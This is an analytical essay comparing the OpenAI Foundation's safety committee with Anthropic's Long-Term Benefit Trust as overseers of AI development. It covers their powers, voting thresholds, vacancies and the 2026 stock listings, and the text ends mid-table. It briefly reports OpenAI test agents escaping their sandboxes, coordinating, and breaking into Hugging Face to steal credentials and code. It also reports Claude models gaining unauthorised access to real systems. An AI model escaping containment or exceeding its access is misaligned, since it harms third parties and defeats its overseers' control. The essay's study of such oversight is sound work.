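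The states' main safeguard is annual training in the directors' separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to stay independent of the company. The company must also have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who is independent. Vélez and Vince both run companies that OpenAI's website lists as customers. OpenAI did not reply when CalMatters, a news organisation, asked what would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

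The Foundation itself has a financial interest in fast growth. Besides its 26% stake, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards releasing models. The directors would not receive the money themselves, but anyone who believes in the Foundation's grants to cure diseases has a good reason to want it to have more money.

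The states required that, by late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. The Foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

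Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's condition requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and that person would have to give up a company seat. There is no sign that California reads it this way.

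Christiano looks like a fairly bold choice. He has warned that fast AI development could soon lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which makes him less dependent on OpenAI's goodwill. The government loses some of his work as a result, because he will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

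Neither Kolter nor Christiano has a vote at the company, so its shareholders cannot remove them. But if nobody else has left, the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards, and six votes would be enough to remove either man under the 2016 rule. Kolter and Christiano would hold two of the committee's five seats if its other members have not changed since 2024.

The committee could halt the release of a profitable model, and the company's board would have to judge that decision by the mission alone. Investors could do little to the committee directly, but they could threaten to withhold money, and employees could threaten to leave, as in 2023. If the directors on both boards gave way, they could replace the committee's members without telling California first, and the new members could lift the halt. The state could sue, but it would have to show that the directors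 had put money ahead of the mission, and the directors might say they had only lost confidence in their colleagues' judgment.

### Two formal delays and an escape during testing

The committee has used its power at least twice. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that requests for more information before the final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

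OpenAI has not published which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. No outright halt is publicly known. The testimony shows that the committee's power is real and that the company has deferred to it. It is weaker evidence that the power would survive a serious conflict, since a short delay that nobody resisted may have done the company very little harm.

A more worrying case arose that summer during testing rather than a release. OpenAI was testing models in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. In May, agents in different sandboxes began exchanging messages through an improvised message board. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three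 days later. Around 700 agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Halting a release could not have prevented the attack, which happened before any release. The committee might have prevented it through its wider authority over development practices if it had known about the earlier warnings, but whether anyone told it is not public. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. Based on this evidence, Not For Private Gain calls the company's compliance with the mission-only rule potentially inadequate. That is a fair suspicion but not proof, since careless engineers can cause the same accident without any director thinking about profit.

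The episode does show a limit on what protected overseers can do. Staff made the important decisions over several weeks during routine work, and a part-time committee with no known staff of its own was unlikely to notice. OpenAI's written procedures have also lagged behind the new structure. As of early September 2026, the company had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the document did not mention that the committee could halt a release. It also did not set out safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had by then put its model Astra in that category for cyberattacks.

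### Fried, Aprill and the stock market

Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", meaning constrained by investors. The Foundation's board still answers to no shareholder, and the duty to ignore profit on safety matters frees the company's directors even further. He and Reiter argue that state supervision makes this worse for investors, because an attorney general will push the directors towards the mission. Fried concedes that the present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", but thinks a structure has to work for decades, under directors who are not yet known.

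Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, is more favourable to the settlement. She told Stokel-Walker that it protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she also said that OpenAI has to publish so little that outsiders cannot tell how well it is governed, and that for directors who also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

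The record since 2025 fits Aprill's worry better than Fried's. The summer's security failures suggest too little oversight, and two requests for delay that met no resistance do not suggest a board about to wreck the company. But the Ben & Jerry's board was also quiet for twenty years, so a single year is weak evidence against Fried's worry.

They would probably agree that a stock market listing is the next real test. Fried said in June 2026 that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI could not do this alone, because ending the California agreement requires both sides' written consent. But the states have already accepted one compromise, and OpenAI would put them under pressure if it said it could not raise money without another.

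OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out listing that year, saying it would be an ill-advised moment with "everything happening with safety". By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), which names no source. The same article reports that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. The article gives no reason for the weak demand, so the demand is not yet evidence that investors are discounting the shares because of the Foundation's control.

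A listing would not by itself end that control, which lasts as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights and the committee's contract will survive. But a listing would let many more shareholders sue over how directors balance profit and mission. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a shareholder needs about $25 billion of stock to bring such a case while the company is private, but would need only $2 million once it is listed.

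## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, added its overseers deliberately, while it was raising money from investors. Former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei founded the company in 2021, and the documents for its first large funding round that year provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect a director from 2023. Anthropic then reworked the legal design and looked for suitable people. The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust in May 2023, when Anthropic closed a $450 million round led by the venture capital firm Spark Capital. This was almost two years after the public dispute at Ben & Jerry's began and six months before OpenAI's crisis.

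When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it said that being a public benefit corporation was not enough because the directors of such a company still answer only to stockholders. It wanted a majority of its board to be chosen by trustees with no financial stake in the company. It expected the trustees to deal with extreme events rather than everyday business, for instance by making sure that Anthropic's leaders had a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before racing to be first to market.

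### A stockholder with nothing to gain

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's, so the trustees must make sure the company balances its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

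The trustees must therefore weigh profit, among other things. Fried and Reiter point out that nothing requires them to ignore investors, and that they could put investors first every time. OpenAI's directors have less freedom, since they may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues.

The trust has five voting trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, with a few narrow powers that keep the arrangement under Delaware law. The trust holds Class T stock, which pays no dividends and would receive nothing if the company closed. The stock's value is the right to elect and remove directors. The trust kept this right under the rules for a listed company set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

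Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees cannot halt a model's release. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive. A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous has to persuade the directors or choose new ones.

The trustees do have a right to information, which OpenAI's directors badly needed in 2023. According to Morley and colleagues, a separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for example to keep customers' data confidential or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. As at OpenAI, the right is useful only if the people who hold it know what to ask for.

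### From one seat to three

At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It would gain a second seat in May 2026 or once Anthropic had raised $5 billion, whichever came first. It would gain a third in May 2027 or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, again whichever came first.

Anthropic raised money much faster than the schedule required. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post based on charter documents obtained from the State of Delaware, dates the trust's second board seat to July 2024 and its third to November 2024. The trust could therefore elect only a minority of the board for its first eighteen months, and the other directors could outvote anyone it chose.

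In most startups, as Weiss describes, the lead investor in each large round gets a board seat, and control shifts over time from the founders to the investors. At Anthropic, investors in the 2023 round and later ones shared one new seat, and the billions they invested let the trustees elect a majority of the board sooner. The company said it gave the trustees power gradually because it wanted room to correct an experiment and thought a young company worked best with few people to satisfy.

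The charter also guards against adding board seats to outvote the overseers. As Fried and Reiter read it, the company cannot change the number of directors without the trust's consent, unless the trust elects at least half of any new ones. Starting from three of five seats, the trust would keep its majority however large the board grew. It would have at least four seats on a board of seven, for example, and at least five on a board of nine.

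After 2023 Anthropic added a rule that certain matters could require the vote of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors. The trust's three directors on a board of five would make up only 60%, so they could still block such a decision but could not pass it without another director's vote. The investors' rights agreement listed the matters, but Anthropic had not published it, so Fried and Reiter could not tell how much the rule reduced the trust's power. Anthropic had removed the rule from its charter by October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026).

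The trust's other protection is advance notice, which since July 2024 has meant five calendar days' warning from Anthropic before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total votes. According to loops, the 2026 charter also requires notice before the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which can veto a sale of its company, the trustees cannot veto these transactions. But if they elect a majority of the board, they can use the five days to tell their directors to vote against the transaction, or to replace any who refuse. Five days is very little time to find a new director. Stein-Perlman would have preferred the notice requirement to apply to transfers of as little as 2%.

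### What a one-year term is worth

After a year-long search, Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's safety committee. The trustees were then to choose their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide whether to renew them.

The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but the company has no vote. Morley and colleagues do not explain whether this requirement covers reappointments. If it does, the chief executive can comment every year on each of the people who check the company's decisions.

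In 2023 Anthropic and its lawyers did not explain whether trustees could remove a fellow trustee in the middle of a term, or by what majority and on what grounds. They also did not say whether trustees vote on their own renewal, or whether a trustee stays on if their one-year term ends before the vote. If a majority can remove a colleague at will, a trustee is no safer than Toner was at OpenAI, whereas requiring misconduct for removal during a term would give a trustee up to twelve months of security.

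Even the better case is not very strong. Assuming the trustees decide by majority, three of them could drop the other two within a year by letting their terms expire. Outsiders might not notice. When two of the founding trustees left in January 2026, Anthropic announced that they had "concluded their terms", which could describe either a trustee who wanted to leave or one whom the others had not renewed.

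The 2023 announcements also did not mention whether trustees receive a fee or who sets it. Fried and Reiter understand that the trust is entitled to a modest sum from Anthropic for its expenses. This makes the trust partly dependent on the company it is supposed to check, though the risk is small if Anthropic cannot reduce the sum after a disagreement.

Rules on these matters would normally appear in the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private for more than three years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement among the exhibits Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its stock market listing. Before then, a trustee considering a confrontation could have read the terms, but outsiders could not judge how secure that trustee's position was.

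### Directors who serve at the trustees' pleasure

Fried and Reiter read the charter as letting the trust remove the directors it elects at any time, with or without cause, though they add that the trust agreement might limit this power. Ordinary stockholders can remove these directors only for cause, under a charter provision that applies to any director. The directors therefore have strong protection from investors but very little from the trustees.

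There is a good reason not to give the directors secure tenure. They attend the company's meetings, get to know its executives and may come to share their views, and the trustees need to be able to remove them if that happens. But this makes the directors' independence from investors depend on five trustees whose own terms last a year. Anyone who could frighten or replace three trustees could influence a majority of the board through them.

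The trustees may also have given up some of their freedom to choose directors. The charter refers to a voting agreement, and loops infers from the charter's wording that the trust is a party to it. The agreement could require the trust to appoint directors in a particular way, but Anthropic had not published it when loops wrote in early October 2026.

### Changing the rules

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a material change to the trust or its rights. First, the trustees and the stockholders can agree to it. Second, the trustees and the company's directors could agree to it, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Without that limit, the trustees could have changed the rules together with directors they had picked themselves. Third, under the failsafe, a large enough majority of stockholders can make the change without the trustees' agreement.

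Anthropic defended the failsafe on the grounds that few people get a design like this right on the first try. The required majority was set to rise over time because the company expected to have more experience, and more at stake, as its technology advanced. The announcement gave no figures, but Stein-Perlman found some in the charter, where they govern changes to the trust's stock. Stockholders can meet the threshold in one general vote or by winning separate votes in three groups.

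| Vote | Needed until November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 | Who could block from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General vote of all voting stock | 75% | 85% | Holders of more than 15% |
| Separate votes, all required: founders' voting common stock | More than half | 75% | Holders of more than 25% of it |
| Preferred stock from the first large round (Series A) | More than half | 50% | Holders of more than half of it |
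| All other voting preferred stock | More than half | 75% | Holders of more than 25% of it |

The figures of 75% and 85% are therefore correct for the general vote. The threshold rose from 75% to 85% in November 2025, which lowered the share needed to block a change from more than 25% to more than 15%. The percentages apply to all outstanding voting stock except the trust's own, so not voting has the same effect as voting against the change.

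But a group that can block the general vote may have no say in the separate votes. Suppose the founders have 30% of the votes, Series A investors 10%, other preferred stockholders 30%, and employees 30%. The employees alone can defeat a general vote. Before November 2025, however, bare majorities in the other three groups could have changed the rules with just over 35% of all votes. Under the later thresholds, they would need 50% of all votes. This hypothetical example shows why the 85% figure overstates the trust's protection. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's phrase "sufficiently large supermajorities" was misleading if it referred to this threshold.

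The founders matter most in both kinds of vote. Fried and Reiter cite an estimate from February 2026 that each of the seven held slightly less than 2% of the company, or about 13% together. Their share of the votes was higher, because many shares carry no vote, including those of Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors. If more than about 14% of the stock was non-voting, the founders had over 15% of the votes, enough to block. In the separate votes, if the founders had equal holdings, any two of them could block, since two-sevenths is more than a quarter.

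So the founders could not have used the failsafe without investors, who probably could not have used it against the founders' wishes. The trustees would be most at risk if founders and investors agreed, as OpenAI's executives and investors did in 2023.

Some early investors might have objected. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the Series A round, and Weiss describes the leaders of Anthropic's early rounds as known advocates of taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. A separate vote for Series A stock could have let that group veto one of the two routes, though it is unclear how the stock was divided among them.

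It is less certain that these numbers apply to the failsafe itself. Changing the charter's rules on the trust also requires the votes of 75% of the directors, or four out of five, so the trust's directors could block a change once there were two of them. Other clauses in the charter seem to forbid weakening the Class T stock without the trust's consent. Stein-Perlman noticed this tension and could not resolve it. Loops found no way in the 2026 charter for other stockholders to override the trust, and concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement.

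Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and related contracts use one harmonised set of amendment procedures. If so, the same thresholds probably apply to all of them. But the lawyers did not confirm the figures, and in May 2026 Fried and Reiter still called the supermajority unspecified. Amending the trust agreement also may not require the directors' vote that amending the charter does. If stockholders could amend the agreement without that vote, they could replace the trustees without changing the charter, and the new trustees could then replace the directors.

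### Who can take the trustees to court

Beneficiaries normally sue when a trustee breaks the rules. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. Delaware law lets the trust agreement name who has that right, and Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The announcements did not give the required percentage or period. A commenter on one of Stein-Perlman's posts guessed that the waiting period was meant to deter raiders who might buy shares, attack the trust and sell at a profit.

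If enforcement has its usual meaning of making trustees keep to the trust's existing terms, it seems unlikely to be the easy way for stockholders to subvert the trust that Stein-Perlman worried it might be. Investors who dislike a cautious decision would have to show that the trustees had broken their duty to balance three broad interests, which is hard to do. However, investors can sue if they think the trustees gave too little weight to profit, while members of the public apparently have no such right if they think safety was neglected. Because the trust is not a charity, it also lacks the kind of supervision that two attorneys general exercise over the OpenAI Foundation.

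Holding stock should help the trustees bring a complaint of their own. A stockholder, unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, has its own claim if the company refuses to seat a director it chose. But the trust holds far too few shares to meet the 2% test for challenging how the board balances profit against the public benefit.

### Powerless or workable?

Stein-Perlman (2024) criticized the trust's design in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, before seeing the charter. Stockholders could override or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic would not disclose. If a few large investors held most of the votes, they might easily assemble a supermajority. They might not even need to vote, because trustees who knew they could be overridden could avoid doing anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic could easily have published the required percentages, so Stein-Perlman took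 its silence as a sign that they were embarrassing.

Some of this criticism has held up better than the rest. Amazon and Google, the investors Stein-Perlman had in mind, turned out to have no votes. The charter figures were also less alarming than they might have been, which Stein-Perlman called a small positive sign while maintaining that the important answers were in the trust agreement. Secrecy was never very strong evidence that the trust's powers were weak. One commenter suggested that the powers were strong and that Anthropic did not want to alarm investors and staff who had just watched OpenAI nearly collapse. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic sometimes boasted of the trust's independence, and the commenter had already conceded that major investors presumably knew the terms anyway.

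Another commenter objected to the word "powerless", arguing that a body is powerless only if the people it is meant to restrain can trivially overrule it, for instance by a simple majority, and that limits on a power do not eliminate it. Stein-Perlman's supporters pointed to OpenAI, whose directors had an unquestioned right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. The objector answered that a better-handled dismissal might have succeeded, and that prediction markets had at times put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50%. The objector seems right about the word, but the OpenAI case still shows that the trustees' power depends on more than the fraction of stockholders needed to overrule them.

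Fried and Reiter call the failsafe a kill switch and approve of it. They expect the trustees and their directors to moderate themselves for fear that investors will use it, which makes a repeat of Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI much less likely. They also think investors would hesitate to use it. If humanity were really in danger, a supermajority of investors would probably not object to a costly precaution, and even if they did, they might fear public anger or government intervention. Investors would be most likely to use the kill switch when the directors were being unreasonable and few people would defend them.

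Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a trustee who can be overruled has less power to pursue the mission and is more likely to do too little. They also doubt that overseers at one or two companies can do society much good, because unrestrained competitors will rush to take up whatever a cautious company abandons.

On both readings, the failsafe would make trustees more careful about offending investors, even if nobody ever uses it. The readings differ on whether that caution would mostly prevent foolish interventions or necessary ones.

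Fried and Reiter's answer depends on investors being able to recognise a real danger. This is plausible after an accident but much less so beforehand, when the evidence may be worrying test results that the company's own researchers dispute, and when delay would cost investors billions of dollars. The trustees would look unreasonable to many stockholders in the cases where early action was most useful. A high voting threshold helps because it can stop a majority that wrongly doubts the danger from getting its way, provided that enough of the other votes belong to people who side with the trustees.

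In practice, those people would probably have to include the founders. Fried and Reiter note that if the founders were willing to give up some profit, other investors might find the failsafe difficult or even impossible to use. They also expect new funding rounds or a stock market listing to dilute the founders' holdings and weaken their ability to protect the trust.

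## How the trust used its powers, 2023 to 2026

Stockholders have reason to use the failsafe only if they dislike something the trustees do. No such conflict became public in the three and a half years before Anthropic's listing in November 2026. In that time the trustees elected four directors, chose four new trustees and gave advice, mostly in private. They also left seats empty for long periods on both Anthropic's board and the trust itself.

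### Nine trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed five founding trustees in September 2023. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained. The table counts the founders' service from May 2023, when the trust took its present form, so their figures are upper limits. It counts service up to 21 October 2026 for trustees still in office.

| Trustee | Background | Service | Stated reason for leaving |
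|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | To December 2023, 7 months | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | To April 2024, 11 months | A post at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | To January 2026, 32 months | None |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | To January 2026, 32 months | None |
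| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 41 months | In office |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | From mid-2025, about 16 months | In office |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court judge | January to August 2026, 7 months | A senior job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | From July 2026, 3 months | In office |
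| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | From October 2026 | In office |

The five who left had served a median of eleven months, slightly less than one term. None is known to have left over a disagreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* gives the reasons for the first two departures, both ordinary for people with other public roles.

The departures of Bahl and Robinson are harder to interpret, because Anthropic (2026) announced only that their terms had ended. They left in January, which is not the anniversary of the trust's creation in May 2023 or of its public launch that September, so either their one-year terms followed some other calendar or they left partway through one. Both praised Anthropic's leaders in the announcement, Robinson for staying committed to safety as the company grew. This praise is only weak evidence about why they left, because people rarely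 criticise a company in its own press release.

Cuéllar's departure raises a different concern. After about seven months as a trustee, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, joining the executives he had been checking. Anthropic pays trustees only for their time and service, but a trustee who hopes for a job there still has a reason to stay on good terms with management, much like the European judges who worried about finding work after leaving the court. Cuéllar had another job to go to, since he had already arranged to return to Stanford University, and there is no evidence that the Anthropic job affected anything he did as a trustee. But Anthropic did not disclose when it first approached him, or whether he stepped back from the trust's business while they talked.

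The trust has had fewer than its full five trustees since December 2023. Matheny's seat was empty for about eighteen months before Fontaine filled it. If each newcomer took the seat that had been empty longest, Christiano's was empty for 21 months, Bahl's for about six, and Robinson's for about nine. On average, the four seats were empty for more than thirteen months, which is longer than a trustee's term. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that when Stubbs joined, one seat had been open since Cuéllar left in August.

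About a third of the trust's capacity went unused between December 2023 and October 2026. It had only three trustees for roughly 22 of those 34 months. If the trustees decide by majority, two of the three could choose the directors and decline to renew the third trustee.

### Fewer safety specialists

Christiano was the only technical AI safety researcher among the founding trustees. Matheny had worked in national security, and Bahl and Shah had run health and development programmes. Robinson came from the effective altruism movement, which has long funded and staffed efforts to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The later trustees came from foreign policy, law, economics and physics.

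Anthropic and the trust have explained each choice separately. They presented Fontaine's appointment as a response to AI's growing effect on national security, and Anthropic described it as part of a commitment to democracy and global stability. Shah said Cuéllar understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. Bernanke was to help with the company's research on AI's economic effects in addition to serving as a trustee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, cited Stubbs's intellectual honesty at a time when AI is changing how scientists work. Several of the announcements also gave a more general reason, which was that AI will affect much more than technology and business, so the trust needs people with expertise in other fields.

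These are sensible reasons for each appointment, but they don't explain why nobody replaced Christiano with another safety researcher. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for the stock market listing, still describes the trust as intended to have expertise in AI safety. Cuéllar had some experience of AI policy from co-leading a California working group on frontier models, but he had left by then. None of the four trustees in office had made a career in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

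That description seems fair, but it is less damning than it sounds. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker may be better at that than an alignment researcher. Well-known people with secure careers are also harder to intimidate. However, a group without a safety specialist may not know which test results to ask for, and is more likely to rely on the company's account of them.

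Fontaine's statement on joining gives some idea of how the trustees consult management about new colleagues. He said conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the trust's team had convinced him that Anthropic took the challenges seriously. It would be odd to join without meeting the chief executive, but a candidate who came away unimpressed would presumably be less likely to join, so the process favours people who think well of the company's leaders.

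### Four directors, slowly

The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024, a year after Anthropic created the trust's stock. Kreps ran Confluent, a data software company. Luke Muehlhauser left the board at the same time to concentrate on his work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025.

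Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) dates the next appointment, that of Chris Liddell, to 13 February 2026. Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Anthropic did not disclose who had appointed him. When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined that spring, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority of the board's seven members, which could be true only if the trust had appointed Liddell.

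| Period | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had elected | Directors in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| May to July 2024 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| July to November 2024 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| November 2024 to May 2025 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| February to spring 2026 | At least 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spring to late May 2026 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Late May to at least 7 October 2026 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

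For about nineteen months, from July 2024 to February 2026, the trust had fewer directors on the board than it was entitled to elect. Nothing obliged the trustees to act as soon as they could, and finding a good director can reasonably take several months, but they were two directors short for half a year.

After Hastings joined, the board's five seats were filled by the two Amodeis, Hastings, Kreps and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who represented investors. The trust could appoint a third director only if someone left or the board grew. Anthropic enlarged the board to seven seats, which let the trust reach a majority without displacing a founder or the investors' director.

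The trust obtained that majority within four years of its creation, the deadline Anthropic had announced in 2023, but fifteen to eighteen months after gaining the right to it. During those months, the threat of using that right gave the trustees some leverage, but the other directors could outvote the ones they had elected.

All four directors had run or helped to run large companies, and Anthropic recommended them largely for that. For instance, it expected Kreps to help it serve business customers. The mission also received some attention. Shah cited Hastings's philanthropy and his interest in AI's effects on society, and Anthropic noted his $50 million gift to Bowdoin College for research on the subject. Narasimhan had spent years bringing medicines through strict regulation. The trustees may have wanted people with enough standing to challenge a founder. But an ordinary company preparing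 for a stock market listing might well have picked the same four, and none of them was known for work on AI safety.

### An empty seat and a casting vote

The trust's directors were a majority of those in office for at most three and a half months, until Kreps resigned. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated on 18 May 2026, still showed him as a director, but he left before the end of the month. Loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest, and there is no sign of a quarrel.

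His departure mattered because an empty seat could lead to a tied board vote. Under the charter in force in early October 2026, as loops describes it, the chief executive decides a tie if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Suppose the trust's four directors want to delay a model and the other three directors want to release it. The trust's directors win four to three if all seven seats are filled, but if one of their seats is empty, the vote is tied and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decides.

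If the board were voting on whether to dismiss Amodei, he would have a conflict of interest and presumably could not break a tie. But a tie would leave him in office anyway, as it would have left Altman in November 2023.

The empty seat may also have affected board meetings. If Anthropic follows Delaware's default quorum rule, four directors elected by the trust could hold a meeting by themselves, but three would need one of the Amodeis or Razavi to attend.

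There is no evidence that Anthropic's board has ever divided along these lines. Directors do not have to vote with whoever elected them. Hastings might side with Amodei, or Razavi with the trust's directors. But the trust's majority was meant for the rare occasion when the board does divide, and for at least four months it would have failed in such a vote. The trustees could have fixed this themselves by filling the seat.

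The seat was still vacant on 7 October. Anthropic's *Announcements* shows no new director between 26 October, when the listing documents were filed, and 10 November, when the company began presenting its shares to investors. No later appointment is known. From August until Stubbs arrived, there were only three trustees, and they had to find two more trustees as well as a director. That may explain the delay, and it shows how vacancies on the trust can lead to vacancies on the board.

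### Advice and decisions

The trustees chose directors and fellow trustees, and nearly all their other known work was advisory. Anthropic has said that they advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society.

The most formal example concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's written rules for handling models with dangerous capabilities. Since its first version in 2023, the policy has required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. The board may still approve a change the trustees dislike, but it would risk having them replace the directors they elected, which is the only way they could enforce their advice. The trustees' advice on particular changes is not public.

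The trustees also reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. This is the clearest known case of the trustees advising on a specific model. But management made the decision, and there is no public evidence that it had wanted a wider release. If it had already planned a limited one, the trustees were supporting management rather than restraining it.

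*The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post and a weaker source, adds that the trust can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. Such a review could help trustees who lack technical expertise, but no request is publicly known.

As far as is publicly known, the trustees can block important decisions only through the directors they elect, which is another reason the empty seat mattered. Some press coverage has made the trust sound stronger. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust itself as able to block such decisions.

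The trust has not publicly removed a director or, as far as is known, publicly opposed management. OpenAI's safety committee has a slightly more visible record because Kolter testified in the Musk trial that it had formally requested two delays. Nobody has questioned Anthropic's trustees under oath in public, and without the trial, OpenAI's committee might look just as inactive as the trust.

Quiet influence by the trustees could explain this record. Executives who know that the trustees can change the board have a reason to consult them early and to drop a plan before it becomes a dispute. But the record would look the same if the trustees accepted whatever the executives proposed, or if they agreed with the executives, which is plausible at a company whose founders share many of the trust's concerns.

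The trust's silence before 2026 is especially weak evidence that the trustees were passive in private, because its directors could not have won a divided vote and a public fight would have achieved little. The vacancies are stronger evidence, though not proof. Filling them was largely up to the trustees, who would probably have done so faster if they had expected to need the votes soon.

The trust faced a harder test on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic later planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kreps's seat was empty, and Cuéllar left the trust for his new job in August. It is not public whether the trustees asked for the review or for anything else.

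## Anthropic's stock market listing and the new voting rules of 2026

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, sold shares to the public at $83 each, and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Fried and Reiter had expected a listing to dilute the founders' holdings and so weaken their ability to protect the trust from other investors. Anthropic prevented this by changing its voting rules before the sale. The trust still elects a majority of the board. The founders, who own about a tenth of the company, now have a majority in almost every other shareholder vote, and new shares cannot dilute that majority.

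Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the change in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The seven founders held roughly equal stakes, which together would have given them only a limited say once the company had public shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic said the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

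### Five classes of stock

Anthropic replaced the October registration statement with a final prospectus in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) is based on the prospectus. The article appeared in a newsletter and lists a bot as co-author, which is a reason for some care, but it links its main figures to the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | General votes | What the holders can do to the overseers |
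|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | None | Elect and remove four of the seven directors |
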